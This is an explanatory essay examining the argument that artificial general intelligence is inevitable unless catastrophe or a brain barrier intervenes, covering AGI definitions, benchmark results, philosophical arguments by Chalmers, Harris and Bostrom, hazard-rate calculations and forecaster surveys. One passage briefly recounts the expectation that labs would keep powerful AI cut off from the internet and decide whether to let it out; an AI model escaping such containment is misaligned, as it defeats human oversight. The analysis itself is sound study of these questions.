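# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable, barring catastrophe or a barrier in the brain?

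## The claim, where it was made, and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, dates the term to 1997, when people used it in contrast to "expert systems", rule-following programs that worked only in narrow fields. OpenAI and several of its rivals now pursue AGI as a stated goal. Whether anyone will build it is a separate question from when, though people often confuse the two in public debate. According to one common argument, which sets no date, people will eventually build AGI unless civilisation destroys itself first or the human brain does something that no machine could reproduce.

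### The exchange of July 2025

The argument appeared in concise form in a reply to a newspaper article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, which the Guardian published on 21 July 2025. In the article, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the talk of inevitability common in Silicon Valley. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. The "effective accelerationists", a movement that wants AI to advance without restraint, go further and derive AGI's arrival from the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely argued that technology comes out of human choices and that people have held back tempting technologies before. One of his examples was human cloning. Nobody has cloned a person, although Lovely says the technique has been within reach for more than a decade.

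A user called Davriellelouna posted the article to a technology community on Lemmy, a network of linked discussion forums. About a day later, a pseudonymous commenter took up its cloning example. The commenter wrote that the nature of technological progress makes the path to AGI seem inevitable, unless the brain processes information in a way that nothing else can replicate, even in principle, or "we wipe ourselves out before we get the chance". If researchers stopped for a thousand years, the commenter argued, their descendants would start again. The commenter did not accept cloning as a counterexample, because a moral boundary holds it back rather than a technical dead end, and thought it naïve to expect people to keep to that boundary forever. For AGI, the commenter saw "no moral firewall strong enough" to hold permanently.

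We can call this the trajectory argument, since the commenter claimed only a trajectory and disclaimed any timeline. Its two conditions, a catastrophe and a barrier in the brain, are exits, meaning ways the world might never get AGI. A moral firewall is a prohibition that holds back a feasible technology because people think it is wrong or too dangerous. The commenter holds that no such prohibition is a third exit.

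The forum post is pseudonymous and has no authority, but it is useful because it briefly states what many people believe. Another user in the same thread wrote that human-level AI would come, "cataclysms notwithstanding", though perhaps not in the next century, and that only extinction could prevent it. The view is common enough that people regularly argue against it. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, disputed AI's inevitability in a 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, and the AI Now Institute complains that talk of AGI lends a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI in general.

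These opponents mostly dispute a nearer-term claim, that AGI is about to arrive and that regulating it is therefore futile. Lovely did too, but conceded that if humans survive for many millennia, nobody can know that they will not eventually build it. Lovely's concern is whether AGI comes in five, 20 or 100 years, and the trajectory argument is compatible with all three. The remaining disagreement between Lovely and the commenter is whether a deliberate refusal to build AGI could last.

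### Three standards

Whether AGI will come depends on what would count as its coming, and on this there is no agreement. Three standards dominate the discussion.

The most familiar definition requires a machine's behaviour to match a person's across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues make this exact in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), using a well-educated adult as the reference point. They adapt tests behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing. Scores on ten abilities add up to a total between 0 and 100%, where 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for two abilities and zero for another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such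 a profile fails however high the average is, because the standard requires parity on every ability, and long-term memory storage is one of the worst gaps. The same paper notes that the definition leaves open whether a machine that performs only when prompted should qualify.

OpenAI's charter sets a second standard, describing AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because it ties the term to consequences anyone could observe. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. A machine could therefore meet the standard, or stop meeting it, without changing.

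ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI systems, uses a third standard in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Existing knowledge doesn't count under this definition, so a machine that had memorised the answers to every exam ever set could still fail if it were slow to learn new skills.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the standard used. The strongest evidence that it does is its ability to learn. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's current test, puts a player into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games, but in the spring of 2026 leading models could solve almost none. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog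 post by ddxgz, recorded scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Astra therefore learned these games in fewer actions than people did, but it cost more. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 a game, bonus included, whereas Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for a set of fewer than 135 games. The foundation declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, while the world outside them is open-ended. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from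 a harness, not the model*.

Astra does worse on paid work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on graphic design, planning research projects and other regular tasks of the staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and judged the output as they would a person's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Astra's successor, met the group's standard for an employee.

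One research group's workload is a small sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, is broader. As of July 2026, the most successful model on it, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% of projects to a professional standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score is still low, but it has risen quickly from 2.5% when the index first appeared. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined this index and two similar tests and concluded that the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that even a high score would not imply that AI could automate whole occupations. Astra is therefore probably further from meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than the scores suggest.

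Whether a system's behaviour counts as general depends on how strictly one reads the standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues require a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concluded in February, seven months before Astra, that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, already met this standard. On the stricter reading of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system fails if it has one serious gap, and only testing can show whether Astra has one. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that several of the proposed dimensions had not yet been directly evaluated.

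### Whether AGI has already arrived

The claim that AGI exists is older than Astra. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues reported "sparks" of it in GPT-4, based on the model's solutions to novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further in 2023, arguing that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas defended the position again in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by separating generality from level of ability, two things the term "AGI" tends to blur. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. If generality defines AGI, it arrived with language models and has improved since.

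Chen and colleagues argue that current LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. This argument has force because no one person can do everything that people can do, and a test that every human would fail is a poor test of human-level ability. It does less to explain why systems that answer so many hard questions still fall short as employees.

Company executives have made the claim with less argument, and their testimony is weak evidence either way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's release, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in a post that AGI had arrived, and mentioned that Nvidia hardware had trained the model and that another 400,000 of its processors were on their way. As the AGI Society observed, neither man gave a definition or a test. Daniela Amodei, the president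 of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models amount to a kind of AGI, because Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reports her view, adds that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, and that each definition tends to resemble whatever that company's latest product does well.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Two pioneers of AGI research also think the machines fall short. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. Ben Goertzel, who had been working with Astra, found that it only did faster what he could already do himself,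 and that it lacked a creative spark. A system could meet Bach's standard of efficiency without meeting Goertzel's standard of originality, or the reverse. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems AGI would have to imitate.

Others reject the question. Johnson holds that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge whether Astra qualifies. Altman, whose company was founded to build AGI, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". The AI Now Institute sees the idea as a way to attract investment and deflect scrutiny. It also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. That finding covers only the prospects for scaling as they appeared in early 2025, so someone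 who believes AI is on course for AGI can still accept it.

The term AGI becomes awkward when money depends on it, as it did in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, traces those agreements. Under the October 2025 version, a panel of independent experts had to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. In April 2026 the two companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence to models and products.

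Whether the trajectory argument is still a forecast depends on the standard for AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI already exists, so neither a catastrophe nor a barrier in the brain can prevent it, and a moral firewall would have to remove it from the world instead of keeping it out. If AGI must do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do, the work trials at Epoch are strong evidence that it hasn't arrived, and the argument is still a forecast that could fail. Treating success by the more modest standard as proof that AI must eventually meet the demanding one makes that forecast look safer than it is.

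### Outside biology, and without consciousness

The exception for a barrier in the brain depends on what it means to reproduce a capacity outside biology. The commenter first wrote of replication "in silicon" but, when another user objected, explained that this meant any non-biological substrate (the material in which a process runs). To reproduce a capacity in this sense is to build something that does what the brain does, such as recognising a face or planning a journey, out of parts that are not living tissue. It need not work the way the brain does, just as a calculator adds without neurons. So even if the brain works by a process that no machine can copy, this is no obstacle as long as some other process can do the same work. Another question in the thread was why the substrate had to be non-biological at all. A computer grown from living cells would not fit the commenter's wording well,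 but it would still do intellectual work.

The definitions above treat intelligence as what a system can learn and do. Consciousness, by contrast, means having experiences, such as feeling pain and not merely withdrawing from damage. People often confuse the two. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who now say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. In the Lemmy thread, one user thought AGI far from inevitable because nobody might ever solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, the puzzle of why physical processes come with experience at all. Another user saw no reason why AGI had to be conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, makes the same distinction in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The danger he fears comes from powerful systems that pursue outcomes effectively, whether or not they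 are aware of anything.

If AGI is defined by performance, an unsolved problem of consciousness could undermine the claim that AGI is inevitable only if some intellectual work required conscious experience. Machines without experience would then do that work badly, and their failure would be observable.

Some critics require more than performance. A user called terrific, who reported a doctorate in probabilistic machine learning, denied that a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad proves an ability to reason, because for reasoning "the process matters". Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, similarly grants that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, but denies that this shows it knows the law. Both objections may be sound as accounts of reasoning and knowledge, but they don't affect the trajectory argument,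 since a machine that did all of a lawyer's work would be just as consequential without a lawyer's understanding. The same reply also argues that current systems do not even behave like someone who knows the law where practice demands it, for instance in valuing truth. This objection is relevant to the trajectory argument because it concerns performance.

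## The argument premise by premise, and the premises it leaves out

Once AGI means a machine that performs as people do, we can write the trajectory argument as a deduction, an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. It takes four premises:

1. People can in principle reproduce the brain's general intelligence outside biology.
2. Technological development continues unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation.
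3. Development that continues long enough yields every reproducible capability that enough people want.
4. No refusal to develop a capability lasts forever.

The conclusion is that people will build AGI unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation first. If no such catastrophe happens, development continues without end (premise 2). Any refusal to build AGI eventually lapses (premise 4), and after that enough people want it. People can reproduce general intelligence (premise 1), so continued development produces AGI (premise 3).

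The forum commenter gave only two ways the conclusion could fail. A barrier in the brain would make premise 1 false, and catastrophe is the exception in premise 2. But the conclusion doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. In one hypothetical case, a civilisation flourishes for a million years and knows the brain to be an ordinary physical machine, but its engineers fail at every attempt to build its equal. In another, the engineers could succeed, but a worldwide ban stops them for as long as their civilisation lasts. Both civilisations lack AGI even though they have met neither a catastrophe nor a barrier in the brain. Premise 3 is needed to rule out the first case, and premise 4 to rule out the second.

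The commenter offers some support for premise 4 in the remarks about cloning and about researchers who start again after a thousand years. The commenter offers little for premise 3 beyond the observation that improving technology is what humans do, which better supports premise 2. People could improve their medicine, materials and spacecraft forever without building one particular machine.

Premise 4 must also exclude permanent indifference as well as permanent prohibition, which is more than the word "refusal" suggests. No law forbids a bridge across the Atlantic, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that people won't build one even in a thousand years, though they could, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He was debating the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, in an exchange published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). Dennett thought much the same of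 conscious AI, since the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he wanted people to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

Chalmers doubted that people would stop at tools. He pointed out that drivers used to follow the route on the screen themselves, until Tesla added a setting that lets the car follow it. He expected armies and stock-market traders to hand over decisions similarly, to gain speed. He seems right about demand, since far more people want cheap intellectual work than want an Atlantic bridge. In any case, Dennett's doubt was about conscious, autonomous machines. A set of tools that did the full range of human intellectual work would be AGI by the performance standard, even if nobody thought of it as a colleague.

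The argument also leaves out a premise about timing. A ban that lapsed for ten years in every century would not last forever, but it could still prevent AGI if building it took thirty years of unbroken work. Short lapses would be enough if researchers preserved what they learned in each one and built on it in the next. Otherwise, premise 4 has to mean that refusals lapse for long enough to build AGI.

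### Whether only a catastrophe could stop progress

Nine years before the forum post, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made much the same case in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He described two possibilities: either people stop making progress in building intelligent machines, or they keep improving them until the machines are eventually smarter than they are. Harris argued that people will keep improving the machines if they can, because intelligence and automation are so valuable. In his view, only something on the scale of a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could stop them, and it would have to stop them permanently, "generation after generation".

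Harris told anyone who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible, or inevitable, to find the fault in one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
- Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

The assumption about the peak matters for machines that far surpass people, but AGI doesn't require it. In a later interview, The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, Harris cut the list to two assumptions, which are close to premises 1 and 2: that intelligence does not depend on the material that carries it, and that progress continues.

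In place of premise 3, Harris claims that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get ...", as he told the TED audience. This is mathematically wrong, because gains can continue forever and still add up to a finite total. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a paper on machines that design better machines, considers a sequence in which one generation improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If AGI lay 30% above the starting point, endless progress of this kind would never reach it.

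The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers. In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain, δ, for every generation. A minimum solves the problem, because if every step adds at least δ, a goal at distance D is at most D/δ steps away, rounded up. Harris stated no minimum. Shrinking gains can still reach the goal if they shrink slowly enough, since the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number. Harris's remark in the interview that even a 3% improvement in intelligence pays for itself is a good reason to expect people to keep trying, but it doesn't show that 3% improvements will always be available.

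Harris put premise 4 bluntly in the TED talk, saying "there's no brake to pull", and gave his best evidence for it in the interview. He recalled that people concerned with AI safety had assumed for years that laboratories would grow more cautious as they approached AGI. They expected developers to keep a powerful system cut off from the internet and then have to decide whether to let it out. Instead, companies connected their systems to the internet and gave them to millions of users without ever facing that decision. This failed prediction is a good reason not to count on companies becoming cautious on their own while they compete commercially. But it comes from a few years in one industry, and premise 4 is a claim about all of the future.

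### Having the capacity and using it

Chalmers was more careful about what could go wrong. His 2010 paper argues that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence, and its first premise is the one that concerns AGI: "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries, a conservative choice when many enthusiasts were predicting decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He defended the premise mainly by arguing that people will be able to emulate a brain, and that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too.

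A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition rests on the idea that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if people have the capacity to build AGI and don't, the reason must lie in their circumstances or their motives. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, when people do not care to build AGI, and active prevention, when some people stop others by legal, financial or military means.

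Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he also thought it far from obvious that any defeater would occur. Harris accepts most of the same reasoning but disagrees here, seeing catastrophe as the only thing that could stop progress. Chalmers was judging the whole route to superintelligence, not just AGI, so he included the possibility that machines smarter than people would decline to build their own successors. He also explicitly included the possibility that most humans will lose the inclination to build human-level AI as it draws near.

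The AI researcher Marcus Hutter came to a similar view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he called disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". He thought resisting technology or market forces was possible but politically very difficult, and cited the slow pace of discussions on climate change. Neither author offered data for these rankings, so they are only informed opinions. They still carry some weight, because both men found the rest of the argument persuasive and did not need a reason to reject it.

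Chalmers also reported a conversation that favours premise 4. He discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. If governments think this way, a refusal to build it will be hard to start. But this reasoning depends on rivalry, and is much weaker if the main powers have already agreed together not to build it and can check on one another.

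### What a general law of technology would deliver

Premise 3 resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), he conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

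Bostrom showed that this is not true by definition, and described two ways it could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for people to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. One can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will hold, because research might effectively cease before it is complete.

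These distinctions matter for a moral firewall. The conjecture allows for a world in which people give up technological development altogether, but not for one in which they refuse only AGI and continue with everything else, assuming that AGI is possible and that no other technology supplies the same capability. A lasting refusal of this kind would be a counterexample to the conjecture, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that a ban on AGI must fail is assuming what is in dispute. Bostrom also expects, more modestly, that people will in the long run obtain most of the important capabilities. That is easier to believe, but AGI might not be among them.

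Even the full conjecture does not imply that people will build AGI, because a civilisation can obtain a capability without using it. Bostrom treats technology as information that people can pass on, so the technology behind a tractor is the knowledge of how to make one, not the tractor itself. On this view, a civilisation could know everything needed to make an AGI and never make one, much as people have refrained from cloning a human being even though Garrison Lovely describes the technique as within reach. The argument still needs premise 4 to get from the conjecture to a working machine.

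The table shows which exits each of the four versions allows. "Yes" means AGI could fail to appear for that reason without making the version false.

| Version | Barrier in the brain | Catastrophe | Refusal or indifference | Excessive difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory argument | Yes | Yes | No | Not considered |
| Harris | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the cause is a shortage of resources |
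| Bostrom | Yes, if it makes AGI impossible | Yes, if research effectively ceases | Yes, if all research ceases or people leave the capability unused | No |

Chalmers's "No" on the brain needs qualifying, since he thought the evidence favoured a mechanical brain but did not regard the matter as entirely settled. A barrier in the brain would count against his premise rather than as a defeater, because it would mean that people lack the capacity to build AGI, and a defeater can only block a capacity that exists.

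### The danger of triviality

Each added exception makes the argument easier to defend, and with enough of them it can no longer be wrong. "AGI will come unless something prevents it" is certainly true, but so is the same claim about a perpetual-motion machine, which the laws of physics prevent. A claim of this form therefore gives no information about what will happen.

Chalmers avoids this problem by counting only a failure to use an existing capacity as a defeater. If anything that would prevent the outcome counted, he wrote, the conclusion would be "near-trivial". Under his definition, if people tried for several centuries, with ample resources and no disaster, and still could not build human-level AI, no defeater would have occurred and the premise would be false.

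The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, complained that Chalmers would not define AI or the more powerful systems meant to follow it. He added that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounted to saying that something is true unless something else proves it false.

Chalmers answers most of this in the published paper. He divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones and defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Pigliucci also thought the argument extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The philosopher Richard Brown replied in *The Singularity, Again* that it relies instead on what evolution has already done. The paper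 supports Brown's reading, since Chalmers warns in it against extrapolating from hardware and names software as the bigger bottleneck.

Pigliucci's objection about intelligence itself was stronger. The three levels presuppose a way to compare the intelligence of different systems, and even Hutter, who agreed with nearly everything in the paper, observed that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition. Chalmers judged systems by their outputs and, where a single scale of intelligence looked doubtful, compared specific abilities such as programming. That is probably enough for a claim about AGI, because we can check whether a machine does people's intellectual work without placing it on a scale from mice to superintelligence. We still have to decide how much of that work it must do.

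A harder difficulty is distinguishing between lacking a capacity and having one in bad circumstances. Chalmers conceded that the line is blurry and that resource limitations, for example, could fall on either side. He thought this would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters for whether the premise is trivial. Suppose AGI turned out to need more energy than any civilisation could spare. A defender could keep the premise by calling the shortage a situational defeater. A critic could reply that people never had the capacity, so the premise was false. If defenders can choose the description after the event, they never have to concede that the premise was false.

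The trajectory argument is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because it allows few exceptions. A permanent ban in a thriving civilisation would refute it. The argument would lose this advantage if its defenders stretched the meaning of "catastrophe". Harris comes close to this when he reasons that whatever permanently stopped technological progress would be, "almost by definition", the worst thing that had ever happened. A prosperous society that decided to stop developing AI would not have suffered such a disaster. If we call its decision a catastrophe merely because AGI never arrives, we could excuse any failure to build AGI in the same way. We need to be able to recognise a catastrophe by its own effects, such as mass death or the loss of industry, before we know whether anyone has built AGI.

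Even when the conditional claim has real content, it helps us forecast AGI only to the extent that we know how likely its exceptions are. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, commenting on Chalmers's paper at a seminar, held that human extinction was more likely than an explosion of machine intelligence. According to Brown, Prinz's scenarios included a global pandemic, a scientific experiment gone wrong and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers disputed Prinz's suggestion that people probably live in a computer simulation whose creators are likely to destroy them before they build superintelligent machines. On more ordinary causes of destruction, such as disease and weapons, he wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and settled for the limited conclusion that the explosion will happen if no defeater occurs. That conclusion is compatible with Prinz's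 pessimism. If AGI were certain without a catastrophe, but a catastrophe had a 60% chance of coming first, the chance of AGI would be 40%.

The argument depends most on premise 4, that no refusal lasts forever. Premise 1 has support even among people who doubt that anyone will build such machines, such as Dennett, who thought the human mind had "no secret ingredients". Premise 2 allows for catastrophe but still has to rule out a peaceful plateau. Premise 3 covers every technology, but the argument needs it only for AGI, for which the abilities of existing systems are direct evidence. There is no comparable evidence for premise 4, which concerns the choices of every future generation. Bostrom points out in its favour that abandoning a line of development would require everyone, everywhere, to give it up permanently, whereas a single successful project would be enough to produce AGI. But the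 trajectory argument requires permanent resistance to be impossible, and Chalmers wrote only that it was "not obvious" prevention could succeed indefinitely, while Hutter thought resistance very difficult but possible.

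## What "eventually" means when no date is given

A single probability such as 40% covers the whole future. To see how it builds up over time, and when it reaches 100%, we need the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If AGI has a hazard rate of 1%, then in any year that begins without AGI, there is a 1% chance that someone builds it that year.

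A civilisation gets through a century without AGI only by getting through every year of it. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of this is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃), continued for a hundred terms. For small hazards, 1 − h is almost the same as exp(−h), the constant 2.718… raised to the power −h, and multiplying such powers means adding their exponents. So the chance that AGI never comes depends only on H, the hazard summed over all future time:

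P(never) = exp(−H)

The formula is exact if the hazard acts continuously rather than once a year. The chance that AGI never arrives is zero if H grows without limit, but stays above zero if H approaches a finite total.

### Constant, fading and competing chances

If the hazard stays at 1% a year, it adds up to 1 after 100 years, and the chance that there is still no AGI is exp(−1), or about 37%. After 500 years it adds up to 5, and the chance is under 1%. People who say "given enough time" seem to have something like this in mind, and in this case they are right.

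Now suppose the hazard starts twice as high, at 2% a year, but shrinks continuously at a rate of 3% a year. Over all future time it adds up to 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. The chance that AGI never arrives is then about 51%, even though the hazard is higher than in the constant case for the first 23 years.

Fading does not always have this effect. A hazard of 1/(100 + t) after t years starts at 1%, halves in a century and keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly that its sum over the years grows without limit. Bostrom gives the general condition in discussing a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. The pattern will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out in each cycle shrinks to zero fast enough.

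A hazard can fade because funders lose interest, because researchers use up the easy ideas, or because repeated failure makes us less confident that AGI is feasible. Say we are 80% confident that it is feasible and would assign it a 2% annual hazard if it is. A century without AGI should then reduce our confidence to about 35%, and the annual hazard we assign from 1.6% to 0.7%. At the start, the chance that AGI never arrives is 20%, the same as our doubt that it is feasible. Anyone who is less than certain that people can reproduce general intelligence therefore already assigns a fading hazard, and allowing more time doesn't remove the chance that AGI never arrives.

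The calculation changes again if another event can permanently prevent AGI first. Suppose AGI, a permanent ban and a permanent catastrophe have constant hazards a, b and c. Whenever the first of these events happens, the chance that it is AGI is a/(a + b + c). If, purely for illustration, the hazards are 1% a year for AGI, 0.5% for a ban and 0.1% for a catastrophe, AGI has a 62.5% chance of coming first. That leaves a 37.5% chance that AGI never comes, even though its hazard never falls.

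| Hazard of AGI | No AGI after 100 years | No AGI after 500 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | under 1% | 0% |
| 2%, shrinking by 3% a year | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Constant 1%, with a permanent ban at 0.5% and catastrophe at 0.1% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The result depends heavily on the ban being permanent. If bans instead last a century on average, with the risk of catastrophe continuing during them and the original hazards returning when they lapse, the chance of AGI rises from 62.5% to about 87%. If they last a thousand years on average, it is still about 74%. This supports the forum commenter's remark that a thousand-year pause would only postpone AGI, although a long pause also gives catastrophe more time to come first. "Given enough time" is a sound argument only if the hazard doesn't fade too quickly and no other exit is permanent,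 and the passage of time cannot establish either condition.

### What forecasters say about dates

Surveys give some idea of the hazard that informed people would assign. One of the most carefully specified is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It set a demanding standard for AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

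The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute gives no sample size for this question, but 264 experts and superforecasters answered another of its questions in both this survey and one in 2025. An 80% chance by 2100 corresponds to an average hazard of about 2.2% a year. The other 20% includes AGI arriving after 2100 and the panel failing to agree, as well as AGI never arriving.

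An older but larger survey shows how much such dates depend on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. From 1,714 answers, they derived a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they asked a separate group of 774 a similar question, about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The estimated time until machines could do every task also doubled, from 17 years to 34, when researchers were asked for the chance by a given year instead of the year for a given chance.

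Respondents to the question about tasks were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. Their answers therefore exclude catastrophe and most forms of refusal. A 50% chance by 2047 is evidence about technical difficulty, and someone could accept it while expecting a ban.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar assumption. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of its forecasters had assumed this without saying so, while the group's supplementary material implied the opposite. In the earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder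 is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, which is a lower bar than AGI.

Recent experience suggests the panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though experts had underestimated it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But underestimating 18 months of progress is stronger evidence about the hazard in the near future than about whether it will eventually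 fade.

### Experts who answer "never"

Few surveys ask directly about "never", and those that do are old. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. A quarter chose "never", 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and the rest chose 10 to 25 years.

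Twenty people is a substantial minority of that group, but they were rejecting superintelligence, a much higher standard than AGI. The popular middle answer is even harder to interpret. Those who chose it included a respondent, quoted by Inverse, who thought "Centuries most likely. But not never", and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who is worried about the technology. Russell and Allan Dafoe objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about timing, and that his result was what one would expect from an earlier survey.

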